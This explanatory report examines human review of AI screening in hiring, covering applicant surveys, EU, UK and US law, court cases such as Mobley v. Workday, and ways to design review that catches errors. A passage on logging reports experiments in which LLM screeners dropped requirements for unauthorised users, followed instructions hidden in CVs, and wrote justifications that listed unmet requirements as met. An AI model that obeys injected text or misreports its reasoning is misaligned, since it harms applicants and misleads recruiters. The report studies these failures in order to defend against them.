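| AI screens first and a person decides among those who pass (compared with AI deciding alone) | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
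| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Participants valued involving a person about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. The value they placed on an appeal changed by less than three points as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%. If they wanted appeals only to correct errors, they should have valued them more when errors were common. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that applicants may value a fair procedure partly for its own sake. They add that participants may instead have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made so many mistakes, or taken the offer of an appeal to mean that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate suggested.

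The choices were hypothetical, the participants came from an online panel, and the appeals required no time or effort. Willingness to apply is also a poor measure of approval. On a five-point scale, participants' intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24, but their rating of the practice's legitimacy averaged 2.85.

The first two rows of the table are the most troubling for anyone who judges human review by applicants' opinions. A person sees the applications the AI would reject only in the arrangement where the AI makes suggestions, yet participants preferred that arrangement by just three points, and the preference did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common. An employer could therefore gain most of the goodwill from human review while giving its reviewers no chance to help applicants the software had wrongly rejected.

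## What the law counts as human involvement

Human involvement in a hiring decision can exempt an employer from some legal duties but not others. Data protection law in the EU, the UK and California puts its main limits on decisions that software makes alone, so those limits don't apply if a recruiter really decides. Colorado's new law and the EU's AI Act cover software that influences a decision, even if a careful recruiter makes the final choice. Discrimination law covers every hiring decision, with or without software.

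Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants for a nursing job and proposes inviting the top 150. A recruiter looks at the list for ten seconds and clicks "approve", which rejects the other 850, including the nurse with the eight-month gap, who is ranked 400th. The table compares this recruiter with one who reads all 1,000 CVs and weighs the ranking against them.

| Law | Applies | Approved in ten seconds | Every CV read and weighed |
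|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | Now | Banned unless an exception applies | Outside the article, unless the ranking still effectively decides |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Now | Usually allowed, with a right to human intervention | Outside these rules |
| Privacy rules (California) | From 1 January 2027 | Notice and information, but often no right to human review | Outside these rules |
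| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | From 1 January 2027 | Notice, explanation and human review on request | The same, if the ranking affected the outcome |
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Now | Yearly bias audit and notice | Outside the law, if another factor counts at least as much |
| AI Act (EU) | From 2 December 2027 | All duties apply, and the employer is probably in breach | All duties apply |

### The EU's rule on solely automated decisions

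Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer may automate the decision if this is necessary to enter into a contract with the applicant, if the applicant explicitly consents, or if EU or national law allows it. An employer that relies on contract or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

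A decision the recruiter approves in ten seconds almost certainly still counts as solely automated. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a token gesture isn't enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This recruiter has the authority to change the decision but hasn't opened any of the CVs.

The hospital could argue that it had too many applications to screen them any other way. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to remove irrelevant ones. That argument is weaker for 1,000 applications, which a recruiter could read in 50 hours at three minutes each.

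Even a real human decision may not take the process outside Article 22. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a person refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was concerned that borrowers would otherwise be unable to get an explanation of the score, because the lender couldn't give one and the agency wouldn't have to.

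A hiring vendor's score could count as a decision for the same reason. The comparison isn't exact, because SCHUFA produced scores on its own account, while a hiring vendor often processes applications on the employer's instructions. When the vendor does so, the hospital would probably be responsible for both the score and the rejection.

Under SCHUFA, it also matters how often recruiters depart from the ranking. If the careful recruiter read the 850 low-ranked CVs and invited only two of those applicants, the nurse's lawyer could argue that the ranking had decided the outcome. The hospital could reply that the recruiter had formed an independent view and usually agreed with an accurate tool. This reply would be stronger if the recruiter had recorded that view before seeing the ranking.

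### "Meaningful" involvement in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate personal characteristics. It also lets the government specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. Ranking nurses by their CVs is profiling, so a ten-second approval would be hard to defend as meaningful.

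The UK's bigger departure from EU law is that it generally allows solely automated decisions, with safeguards, whereas the EU bans them with listed exceptions. The hospital must tell the nurse about the decision and offer the same chance as under the GDPR to respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. This is close to the kind of appeal that has the strongest ethical case. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses specially protected information, such as a note on the CV that the gap was for cancer treatment.

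These safeguards do not apply if the human involvement is meaningful. The employer is the first to judge whether it is, and the ICO found that some employers had judged wrongly.

### California's test and its exception for hiring

California's rules on automated decisions, made under the state's consumer privacy law, contain a more precise test. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover technology that makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must

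- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The recruiter who spends ten seconds on each applicant may meet the first and third conditions but clearly fails the second. The hospital must therefore tell applicants in advance how it uses the software and, if they ask, explain how the software processed their information and what result it produced.

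In many other settings, the business would also have to offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Under an exception for hiring, an employer need not offer either if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The nurse could therefore have a right to an explanation but not to a human review. The hospital might struggle to prove that it qualifies for the exception, since few employers know how well the applicants they rejected would have performed.

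California's rules also cover fewer employers than Colorado's. They apply to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or get most of their revenue from selling or sharing it. California's privacy law generally leaves out nonprofits, so a charitable hospital could be exempt. Colorado's law includes nonprofits and has no size threshold, which makes it more relevant to aid charities, though UN agencies have their own internal rules and tribunals.

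Another California law, SB 947, covers discipline and dismissal rather than hiring. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision using other relevant information. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the law applies from 1 July 2027, and its duties to notify workers and describe their data also concern discipline and dismissal.

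None of those duties helps a rejected applicant. The law also bans some uses of automated systems, and those bans could conceivably apply more broadly. According to a California Legislature (2026) analysis, an earlier version of SB 947 covered hiring among other employment decisions. But employers should not treat the bill as a general requirement for human review in recruitment.

### Colorado's right to a second look

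Colorado's law depends first on whether the software "materially influences" a decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the software's output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The ranking of nurses meets this test when the recruiter approves it in ten seconds. It can also meet the test when the recruiter reads every CV, if the ranking changes who gets an interview.

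The definition excludes some tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer. That could leave out the unchecked interview summaries that Surati and colleagues described, even though a summary that omits the nurse's best answer can hurt the application as much as a low score.

If the ranking contributes to a rejection, the hospital has 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language and tell the nurse how to use their rights. The nurse can ask to correct factual errors, such as a wrong licence date, but not the score itself. They can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the law defines in detail. The reviewer must

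- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- understand the tool's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of information it uses and the main factors behind the result.

The law also requires that the reviewer not "default to the system output". A recruiter who spent ten seconds on the original list would fail this test, but the law does not require every first decision to pass it. The nurse gets a proper review only after the decision, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the hospital may have filled the job by the time the explanation arrives.

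Enforcement also has limits. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a summary of the law as enacted, says the law creates no new right to sue, so applicants can sue over discrimination only under existing laws. The attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must first give an employer 60 days to fix a violation if a fix seems possible.

Governor Jared Polis signed the law on 14 May 2026. It replaced Colorado's broader AI Act of 2024, which never took effect. In May, the law firm DWT warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI could delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave its start date as 1 January 2027.

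The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same date. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* reported that the August draft set out who could conduct a human review and offered two competing tests for which tools the law covers. The choice of test would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools. The US Chamber of Commerce objected to parts of the October draft. Its submission, Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least a year to comply and quoted the attorney general's office as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. An employer that makes an honest mistake in early 2027 may therefore face little immediate risk.

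### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 does not require human review. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and give applicants at least ten business days' notice. The audit compares selection rates or scores by sex and race, but not by age or disability. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor adverse impact ratio and keep using the tool under this law.

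The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, so the law applies only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. A ten-second approval relies on the ranking alone, so the law covers it. If the careful recruiter gives clinical experience as much weight as the ranking, the employer can say the law doesn't apply. The law probably doesn't cover a fixed rule against six-month gaps either, because it is limited to tools that use methods such as machine learning or statistical modelling. The nurse could therefore get less protection from the city when a cruder tool rejects them.

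Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. But an employer that decides the law doesn't cover its tool publishes nothing, and applicants have little reason to suspect a violation. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department.

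The department had also reviewed 32 companies' websites and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Those cases were not proven violations, since an outsider often can't see what software a company uses or how much weight it gives a score. Even so, the difference suggests that the department missed problems that a closer review could find.

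### The EU AI Act's duties

The EU AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It exempts some tools that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. A program that only converts CV files into text might be exempt, but one that ranks nursing applicants would not be, no matter how carefully a recruiter checks the ranking.

Article 14 mainly concerns the vendor, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override a result, and stop the system. A score of 72 with no explanation and no way to change the decision would make such oversight very difficult.

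Article 26 sets out what the employer must do. It must

- follow the vendor's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure the data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and report the problem if it appears to present a serious risk
- keep automatically generated logs for at least six months where it controls them
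- tell applicants that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them.

Neither article requires a person to read every CV. Oversight should be proportionate to the risk, so the hospital might be able to justify reviewing a well-chosen sample of rejections. The ten-second approval is much harder to justify, because the recruiter may have the training and authority to override the ranking but has no time to use them. The Act sets no minimum time per application, so a regulator would have to judge whether the whole arrangement was effective. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

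These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems. Until then, a rejected applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

### Discrimination law and the first screen

US employers can be liable for using a practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. This is called disparate impact. Under Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination based on race, sex and some other characteristics, an employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but adding a human reviewer is not in itself a defence.

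The Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *Connecticut v. Teal* shows why even a good reviewer may come too late if a screen has already rejected applicants. Connecticut used a written test to decide which employees could be considered for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of White candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates who had taken the test and 14% of the White ones. The court still allowed Black employees who had failed the test to challenge it, because the fair overall result did not help them. A hospital whose reviewers correct the balance among the 150 applicants they see could face the same kind of claim from applicants among the 850 screened out.

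The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. Applicants can still sue, because an executive order can't repeal Title VII, but they now have to find the evidence and pay for the case without much help from the agency. State law can also differ, and Mills reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026.

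### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading private case is against a vendor rather than an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*).

Workday didn't employ anyone who rejected Mobley, so the case depends partly on whether it acted as the employers' agent. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the agency claim proceed because employers had allegedly delegated part of the traditional work of hiring to software that recommended some people and rejected others. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied, which supported the allegation that no person had made the decision.

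In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join an age discrimination claim as a group. Employers had made different final decisions about them, but the applicants shared the complaint that biased recommendations had forced them to compete on unequal terms. On that reasoning, a recruiter's final decision doesn't undo an earlier disadvantage.

In its latest ruling, in June 2026, the court held that Workday must also face claims under California law, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported. Workday had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge called this argument "odd" and suggested that it could expose the California company to the laws of every state and of other countries. None of these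 rulings decided whether the software discriminated.

Human decisions are now central to Workday's defence. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November. They oppose a class action that could include millions of applicants and ask the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each employer chooses and configures the features, and that the employer's recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. Workday says the court would therefore have to examine its role job by job, which would make a group case impractical.

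Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. That may be its strongest point, since someone the software never assessed can't have lost a job because of its score. A weaker argument is that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so these reports can't show whether the rejection rates were the same.

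If a recruiter at one of those employers had approved a ranked list in ten seconds, Workday could call the approval a human decision. The applicant could reply that the recruiter had only passed on the ranking, as participants often did in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. If the recruiter had read every CV, Workday would have a better argument, but the employer could still face a claim about its own decision. The judge is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

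In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, two jobseekers argue that Eightfold's assessments of applicants are consumer reports, like credit reports, and that the company failed to follow the laws that let people see such reports and dispute mistakes. Eightfold denies wrongdoing. The jobseekers' argument doesn't depend on who made the hiring decision. If they are right, applicants would have those rights however long a recruiter spent on the report.

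## How review can be designed to catch errors

An employer can satisfy a legal test for human involvement and still run a review that misses most of the software's mistakes. Small changes to the reviewer's task may help, such as hiding the software's score at first or including a sample of rejected applications. Researchers have tested most of these changes in medicine, simulated court cases or online experiments, where they know the right answers, but rarely on recruiters at work. The results can help an employer decide what to try, but the employer still has to check that the design works on its own applicants.

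### Judging before seeing the score

If reviewers rate a candidate before seeing the automated score, the score can't sway their rating, and a second opinion adds most when it is independent. Agudo et al. (2024) tested this order with simulated criminal cases. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Half rated each case before seeing a fictitious AI's assessment, and half rated it afterwards. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged first, 66.2% rated that case correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the assessment.

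Most of that advantage disappeared at the next step. Once the first group saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of people who saw the AI's assessment first. That difference could be due to chance. Few people in either group adopted the AI's answer, and most of those who were wrong chose "medium" instead. A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, had the same result.

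An employer that asks for a first judgement should therefore keep a record of it that the reviewer cannot overwrite. Agudo et al. suggest that a third party should settle disagreements between the person and the AI. If a recruiter and the tool disagreed about 100 of 1,000 applications, a second recruiter would need about five hours to read those 100 at three minutes each. The first recruiter would already have spent 50 hours on the full pool, so this design suits small pools or longlists.

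Recording the reviewer's confidence also helps. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 27 people whose first answers differed from an AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident and 35.9% when they had been most confident.

Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's advice has drawbacks besides the extra time. According to *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, delaying the advice can make people less likely to accept it whether it is right or wrong, and users find such systems less useful. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which the methods that best reduced over-reliance were often those people found most frustrating. The benefit is also uncertain. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment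 on psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three methods of forcing people to think first all failed to reduce the AI's influence.

When the AI is very good, people who make their own judgement before seeing its output may do slightly worse. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% on average and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first did significantly better than those who saw it second, by 8.9 percentage points.

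The transcripts from that trial also suggested that the AI's analysis drew on the doctor's answers when it received them with the case, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently. An employer that wants two independent opinions should finish the automated scoring before the software receives any of the recruiter's notes.

### Hiding the rank order

A ranked list shows reviewers which candidates the software rated higher, even without scores. People also tend to favour whatever is near the top of a list, which researchers call position bias. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) modelled a human-like screener and found that the screener could treat similar candidates differently because of where they appeared, while still filling its quota.

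*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) found that users of a platform for short one-off jobs were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark the 16th recommendation as a favourite than the first. The platform had not randomised the order, so better matches may have been placed higher, which could explain the difference.

Employers can shuffle the applications, preferably differently for each reviewer. They should also keep a short list on one page. The experiment in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) showed all ten candidates on one screen because some participants might otherwise have looked only at the first page.

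Shuffling does little harm if the reviewer will read everything. If the reviewer has time for only 60 of the 150 applicants who passed the screen in the earlier example, a random order would on average give them 28 of the 70 strong ones (60 × 70 ÷ 150), and a useful ranking would give them more. The employer could instead take the top 60 and shuffle those, though the other 90 would get no review.

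### Scoring against a written rubric

A rubric lists the criteria for a job and describes the evidence that earns each mark. This lets a reviewer check the evidence for each mark, not only whether the software's answer seems reasonable.

A simulated study of breast imaging suggests that people stick to their own judgement better when they rate specific features than when they make the final decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors put scans into standard categories and separately chose how to manage each patient. Some of the AI's risk estimates were wrong, and in 19.4% of the cases that trainees had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. They chose the right management after a wrong category in only 4.3% of evaluations.

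A reviewer might correctly give a nurse full marks for clinical experience and then reject them because the software did. The employer could prevent this by adding up the rubric marks with a fixed formula and asking the reviewer for a written reason whenever the decision departs from the total. This fits Kuncel and colleagues' finding that experts are better at collecting information than at combining it.

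Most of the effort goes into writing the rubric, which needs someone who knows the ward. An LLM can draft one quickly, but someone has to check the draft, as the faulty AI-written guide in Surati and colleagues' interviews showed. A rubric also can't cover every unusual career, so reviewers need a way to record evidence it leaves out.

### Showing evidence from the CV

Many vendors now show the AI's reasoning beside its recommendation, rather than a number alone. One of the few experiments built around a hiring task found that this made reviewers worse at using what they knew.

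In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Participants decided on each candidate, then saw an LLM's recommendation and decided again. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit from meeting the candidate. The researchers told them that the AI lacked this rating, which mattered more than either of the others.

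| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when they knew more than it did | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 77.3% | 18.2 |
| Recommendation and brief reasoning | 81.3% | 16.2 |
| Recommendation and long reasoning | 81.7% | 15.0 |

Participants still benefited from the extra rating, but less so when they could read the AI's reasoning. Deciding first did not prevent this. The task was artificial, with three ratings and a formula that determined the right answer, so experienced recruiters with real CVs might behave differently.

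Evidence is more useful when the reviewer can check it quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared ways of presenting AI advice to people judging tutoring sessions. Wrong advice led to more mistakes in every format, but highlighting the relevant passage did not make over-reliance notably worse. In medicine, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* reports that people engaged more deeply with an AI's output when it contained an explanation but no recommendation.

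A screening tool could quote the line of the CV relevant to each requirement without judging whether the candidate meets it. A recruiter can compare "licence valid to June 2028" with the requirement for a valid licence in seconds. This works much less well when the tool reports that something is missing, because the recruiter has to read the whole CV to confirm it. False rejections often depend on such claims, so recruiters should use the time they save on matches to check reported gaps.

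### Giving reviewers time and authority

No experiment has established how long a reviewer needs to check a CV, but some schedules, such as 17 seconds per rejection, make checking impossible.

Reviewers may also decide that full checking is unreasonable. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes research in which pilots said they would not trust an AI blindly but rejected the idea of reviewing every recommendation. Related experiments found that over-reliance grew with repeated use, even when people used the AI only in short sessions spread over time. A review process that works in its first week may therefore need retesting after six months.

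The authority to overrule a system is of little use if overruling it is harder than agreeing. Agudo et al. describe RisCanvi, a system used in Spain to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials need another person's approval to change its estimate, and they agree with the system more than 95% of the time. This doesn't prove that the extra step discourages changes, since the estimates may often be right. Employers can easily avoid making disagreement harder by asking recruiters for a reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation.

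Warnings are easy to add to a review. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report three experiments set in a medical context, in which warning people about AI errors reduced the bias they picked up from the AI. But the European professionals studied by Gaudeul and colleagues also received a warning and still absorbed the AI's bias. The evidence for having reviewers take an implicit association test first is tentative. Both measures are reasonable additions to a review, but they are poor substitutes for giving reviewers time.

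### Logging decisions and reasons

A useful log records the reviewer's first judgement, the software's recommendation, and the final decision, including who made it and why. The employer can later check how people hired through overrides did in the job and tell the reviewers, who otherwise get little feedback.

The log also needs to show whether an applicant had a required qualification or someone waived it. Roy and colleagues point out that an applicant can pass either way. If the record shows only "requirement met", nobody can later tell which happened.

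Their experiments show how an LLM can blur this distinction. The models complied 65% of the time when a user without permission asked them to drop a requirement and shortlist an applicant. That fell to about 1% when the prompt stated each user's permissions and marked the user's text as separate from the hiring rules. Instructions hidden in a CV could also change decisions. Similar protections greatly reduced this for some models, but one model kept following hidden instructions even when the prompt included a warning and marked the CV text.

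In all 93 cases where such a request or hidden instruction reversed a decision, the model's justification also had a new problem. In one case, the justification listed unmet requirements as met. A recruiter who read only the justification would see a consistent, well-explained shortlist. The log should therefore link to the original CV, and the software around the LLM should control who can grant exceptions. Roy and colleagues did not test whether better records help reviewers find mistakes, and reasons that recruiters copy and paste probably won't help.

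### Planting test cases

An employer can measure how well reviewers catch errors by adding applications with known answers and deliberately wrong recommendations. Medical researchers use this method. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

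Experience gave more protection in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers assessed 20 cases. For scans where the AI's results included a planted false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. An employer can't assume that its senior recruiters resemble either group, so it has good reason to test them.

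Suppose a hospital plants 20 wrongly rejected applications over several months and a recruiter catches 12. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.21, or 21 percentage points.

The true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 81%, so the result is too imprecise to compare individual recruiters, but it would show if the review were catching almost nothing. Reading the 20 applications takes an hour. The hospital also has to write believable CVs, include some invented applications with correct recommendations so that recruiters don't learn to reject everything suspicious, and remove all the invented applications before anyone makes an offer. Recruiters should know that the hospital runs these tests, even if they don't know which applications are invented.

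### Sampling the rejected applications

All these methods can improve the review of applications that reach a person. To find mistakes among the others, someone has to read some of the applications the system rejected.

In the earlier example, the tool rejects 850 applicants, 30 of them strong. If the employer reads a random 85, each strong applicant has a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one is

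1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96.

The reviewer still has to recognise the strong applicants in the sample. If the reviewer recognises half of them, each strong applicant has a one in 20 chance of being both sampled and recognised, and the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79. The table gives results for other sample sizes, assuming three minutes per application.

| Applications read | Chance that at least one is strong | Chance of finding one if the reviewer recognises half | Reading time |
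|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (2%) | 45% | 26% | 51 minutes |
| 43 (5%) | 79% | 53% | 2 hours 9 minutes |
| 85 (10%) | 96% | 79% | 4 hours 15 minutes |
| 170 (20%) | 99.9% | 96% | 8 hours 30 minutes |

Finding one strong applicant among those rejected proves that the tool makes false rejections but is little help in estimating how many. A sample of 85 would contain three strong applicants on average. If it contained exactly three, the 95% confidence interval for the whole group would run from roughly 6 to 85 strong applicants. If the employer sampled 85 rejected applicants for each of ten similar vacancies and found 30 strong applicants among the 850, the interval would narrow to between 2.3% and 4.8% of rejections.

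Reviewers can also mistakenly judge applicants to be strong. About 82 applicants in the sample are not strong. A reviewer who wrongly approved 5% of them would pick out about four, more than the one or two strong applicants they would recognise. The employer should interview the people the reviewer picks out before concluding that the tool is at fault.

The reviewer must also be able to disagree with the tool. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye scans, notes that a final human decision can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them. A recruiter who also distrusts employment gaps will confirm the mistake when reading the nurse's application. Mixing sampled rejections with applications that passed, without labels showing which are which, would help. So would sampling more heavily from any knockout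 rule that rejects many people. If the gap rule had removed 40 of the 850, a recruiter could read all 40 in two hours.

### The UN University prototype

The United Nations University (UNU) has built a CV-screening prototype that uses some of these ideas. According to UNU's *Exploring AI-Assisted CV Screening*, an LLM first reads the job advert, sorts the required skills into groups and sets how many skills an applicant needs from each. The number should be one for "paediatric, neonatal or maternity experience" and three for "triage, wound care and record-keeping". The recruiter can see and correct these numbers before any scoring, and the documentation calls this the most valuable check in the process.

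The LLM then reads each CV, along with any written answers to screening questions, and lists the skills it finds evidence for. Ordinary program code counts the skills on that list and compares the total with the required number, so the LLM can't get the count wrong. At the more detailed settings, code also calculates the overall score:

score = 0.40 × skills + 0.35 × responsibilities + 0.20 × education and experience + 0.05 × cultural fit.

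The code's arithmetic is reliable, but it depends on the LLM's reading of the CV. If the LLM misses the nurse's neonatal work, the code counts it as zero. The code can also miss a skill that the LLM describes in different words from the advert, though the system records when the code's result differs from the LLM's.

Recruiters can have several LLMs assess the same applicant. The system puts the applicants with the most disagreement between models at the top of the list. It flags an applicant if the models disagree on whether the person is qualified or if their scores differ by at least 15 points. The recruiter compares the assessments, chooses "advance", "hold" or "reject", and can add notes. This directs a recruiter's time sensibly, but it won't draw attention to a mistake that all the models make.

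The recommended workflow has the same weakness as many commercial ones. Everyone gets a quick assessment, but only the top group gets a detailed one, so a strong applicant who scores badly at first gets the least scrutiny. The quick settings rely on a single score from the LLM, without the skill-by-skill count. The detailed settings include an instruction to treat employment gaps of more than six months as a red flag, which would count against the nurse unless the recruiter edited that instruction.

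An employer that copied UNU's privacy design would also need to check whether names reach the LLM. UNU's documentation states that the scoring step leaves out names. But it also states that this step now receives the full text of the CV, which usually has a name at the top, and the text-cleaning step doesn't remove names.

UNU Campus Computing Centre's *AI-Assisted CV Screening* describes a prototype that divides work between an LLM, code and a recruiter. It lists tests for bias, comparisons with experienced recruiters and checks against later job performance as future work, and UNU does not use the prototype for actual hiring. The prototype is therefore an example of how to divide the work, not evidence that this division catches errors.

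### What appeals found at Services Australia

The Merit Protection Commissioner's *Annual Report 2021-22* (2022) describes a new selection process that Services Australia, the government agency that runs welfare and health payments, tried in December 2020. About 18,000 people applied for jobs at two grades. An outside provider assessed them in online stages, including psychometric tests, questionnaires and self-recorded video answers, using AI-assisted and automated selection. Applicants had to reach a set standard at each stage to continue. No selection panel sifted or interviewed them. The agency then promoted 747 existing public servants from the pools of successful candidates.

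Some Australian public servants can ask the Merit Protection Commissioner, an independent official, to review a promotion. A committee of three compares the person promoted with the people who challenged the decision. It reads the recruitment records, references and new statements from both sides, and may hold interviews. It can overturn the promotion only if it finds that a challenger has more merit, and the agency must accept the result.

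The Commissioner received 279 applications about this recruitment round. Committees reviewed 115 promotions and overturned 11, or 9.6%. In the rest of the public service that year, they overturned one of 154. The overall overturn rate rose from 0.66% the year before to 4.46%, according to The Mandarin's *Third-party AI throws spanner in works for fair APS recruitment process*.

Each promoted candidate had passed every stage, so a routine check of their results would have found nothing wrong. The committees found the errors by comparing two people directly and using evidence the online process had not considered. The Commissioner concluded that the process had not always identified the best candidates. Services Australia reviewed the process and planned changes for later rounds.

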